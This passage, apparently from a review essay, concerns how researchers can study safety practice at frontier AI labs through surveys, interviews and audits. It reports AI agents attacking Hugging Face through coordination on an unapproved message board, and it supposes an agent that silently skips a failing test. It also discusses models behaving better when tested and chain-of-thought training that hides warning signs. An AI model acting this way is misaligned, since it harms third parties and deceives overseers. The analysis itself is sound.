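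More training for practitioners, which many papers in the review recommend, can't solve the problem for some of the gravest risks, because the methods to teach don't exist yet. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the policies in which 12 AI companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. They found that measures against losing control of an AI system were badly underdeveloped, and that companies typically described open research directions instead.

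More than 100 papers reported that responsible AI tools and guidelines were too abstract for real development work. Labs can avoid much of this problem by writing tests for their own models, but those tests can soon become too easy, as happened with most of Anthropic's tests of how well Opus 4.6 works on its own. Labs also face evaluation awareness, a problem that users of fairness toolkits did not have. A language model that recognises a test might behave better during the test than after release, whereas a hiring model scores an applicant the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

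Lack of access to the model is the barrier that applies least to frontier labs. Downstream developers usually can't inspect the original training data, whereas a frontier lab controls the whole training process. But Deng and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which the companies that build products on a model may have data about real users that its developer lacks. If a bank uses a lab's model to answer customers, the bank has the conversations and knows the customers' ages. The lab would need the bank's help to find out whether older customers get worse answers.

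### Deadlines, authority and fear

Competition gives frontier labs at least as much reason to hurry as it gives other companies. Months before OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

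Product teams gave much the same answer to the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed. The Times saw the messages, so its account doesn't depend only on the employees' memories. But the account covers only one exchange at one company, and it can't show that better monitoring would have prevented the attack.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, describes the pressure as more general. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI hurries from launch to launch without enough time to be careful. OpenAI replied that it is continually improving its safety and security work. Robinson also described the company's policy of "iterative deployment", which The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) explains as releasing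 systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. Product teams in the 2019 fairness study often found problems only after release because they had missed them earlier, whereas a company using iterative deployment expects to find some problems then.

Money only partly protects labs from this pressure. Deng and colleagues report that startups find it harder than large technology companies to support responsible AI work, because they are struggling to survive and have no dedicated teams. Frontier labs can pay for such teams and their computing power, but money doesn't give them more time before a competitor's launch. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Labs can still slow down, and The News International reported in October that OpenAI was pausing training.

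Published safety policies are the main reason to expect safety staff at these labs to have more authority than their counterparts elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 policies would have scored 54 per cent. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who could make the final decision or veto a release. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

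These scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company may have internal auditors without mentioning them in its policy, or promise an audit and not carry it out. Low scores are also unsurprising in a young industry, and some of the 12 companies, such as Cohere, don't train the most capable models. The scores do show that having a safety policy is weak evidence that safety staff can stop a launch.

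The policies have more legal force than the AI principles companies published in 2019. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own policy, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law might make companies keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less, or to word their promises too loosely to break easily.

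Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a safety team still exists. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team remains. Employees can usually report reliably whether their company has such a team, but after a reorganisation even that can be open to interpretation.

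The evidence on fear of speaking up is recent and disputed. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

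In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. Even if the company's account is right, colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid conversations that the company would have allowed. But some lab researchers can object with less risk than the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in 2024 and publicly criticised his former employer. Staff with less sought-after skills, or with visas tied to their jobs, may not be able to do the same.

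### When staff describe work they did not do or see

Staff accounts from frontier labs are harder to interpret partly because few people know the full training process, and the older studies offer little help with this. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how this can go wrong. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning that developers read when they monitor a model. If training rewards or penalises this reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever earns a good score, and the developers may miss warning signs.

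Anthropic reported that, while it was training Claude Mythos, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of these chains of thought to the reward function, the part of training that scores the model. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. Redwood Research also describes an earlier error that affected a much smaller part of Opus 4.6's training, and a miscommunication about the same issue with Opus 4.

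Before Anthropic's staff discovered the error, they could have told an interviewer in good faith that they kept the reasoning away from the reward function. Interviewing more of them would not have helped if they all held the same mistaken belief. This problem is different from forgetting or wanting to look good, because an employee who did neither would have given the same wrong answer.

The other feature is that AI now writes most of the leading labs' code, so staff increasingly describe work they did not do themselves. The effect on self-reports has to be inferred. Suppose an engineer has an AI agent run a set of safety tests, and the agent reports that the model passed. If the agent skipped a test that kept crashing and didn't mention it, the engineer will sincerely report that the team ran every test. The engineer may also know less about why a test failed than someone who had written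 it, which would make answers about obstacles less reliable.

The Hugging Face attack shows how wrong people can be about what agents have done. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had believed one or two agents attacked the company directly, but METR found roughly 700 had. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Errors about routine testing may be much smaller, since the agents in this incident were doing something nobody had asked for. Agents that work through software can leave more detailed records than people do, so checking what happened may become easier even as staff accounts become less reliable.

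### Study designs for secretive companies

A survey could ask staff about their lab's last model release instead of its usual practice. It could ask how many days safety testers had with the final version, whether any result changed the release date, and whether the respondent saw the test records or heard about them from a colleague or an AI agent. But only a few people may know the answers, so an employer could guess who gave them. There are also only a handful of frontier labs, so an unusual release would distort the results more than it would in a survey of hundreds of product teams.

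Researchers can ask sensitive yes-or-no questions using a method called randomised response. Suppose they ask, "Did you keep quiet about a safety concern before the last release?" Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal whether that person kept quiet, but researchers can still estimate the share who did. If *r* is the share of "yes" answers, the estimate is 2*r* − 1, so 60 per cent "yes" answers would mean that about 20 per cent kept quiet.

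This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 200 randomly chosen respondents, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 6 to 34 per cent, compared with about 14 to 26 per cent if everyone answered the question directly and honestly. Some people may also refuse to say "yes" when the coin toss requires it, which would make the estimate too low.

Former staff no longer depend on the lab for a salary or promotion, and some have seen many releases. Robinson could compare the time available for safety work across 12 launches. Field and colleagues have already interviewed former lab researchers, though about automated research. But people who leave may be more dissatisfied than those who stay, and some join competitors. Fortune (2025) quotes Leike's charge that OpenAI had let safety "take a back seat to shiny products", which he made as he was leaving for Anthropic. He may well have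 been right, but researchers should also find people who left for ordinary reasons, perhaps by contacting everyone named on a lab's older papers. Confidentiality agreements may still limit what former staff can say, and their knowledge soon goes out of date.

According to Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun studies lab culture by going to Silicon Valley's AI parties and conferences and holding off-the-record interviews. This can reveal attitudes that a questionnaire would miss. Sun describes one person who thought AIs deserved to survive more than humans did, though she did not think this view was common in the labs. However, people at parties talk more about what they believe than about how they tested a model.

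Researchers could also interview the training, safety and product teams separately about the same release, then compare their accounts. They might ask when each team learned of a fault, who decided what to do, and what changed as a result. If the safety team reported a fault in March and the product team first heard of it in May, the researchers would know where to look for the delay. Agreement between the teams is reassuring only if they have separate sources of information. If three teams each have an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly believing that a test took place, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 per cent, but it is 20 per cent if they all rely on the same report. The teams might also agree because the lab prepared them to give the same answers.

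Researchers can also compare employees' accounts with the documents a company publishes, but they need to save every version. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, fixing model names on several figures and an error in the description of a result. Someone who compared an employee's account with the uncorrected version, without seeing the list of changes, might blame the employee for the company's mistake.

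The most direct design is to let outsiders read internal records and question the people who made them. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report noted. A similar visit could establish which safety tests a team ran before a release and what it did with the results. Six days may be enough to investigate one incident, but not to learn how a company usually works. Deng and colleagues suggest that researchers could join a company's daily work for longer, but a researcher who depends on the company for access may hesitate to criticise it.

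In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular audits that would include staff interviews and access to training processes and records of decisions. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements, or AI could summarise material that the company can't share directly. Readers would then have to trust those auditors, or an AI summary that might leave something out. Companies can also influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. Brundage and colleagues want auditors eventually to be able to rule out significant deception by the company, but say this is not yet feasible.
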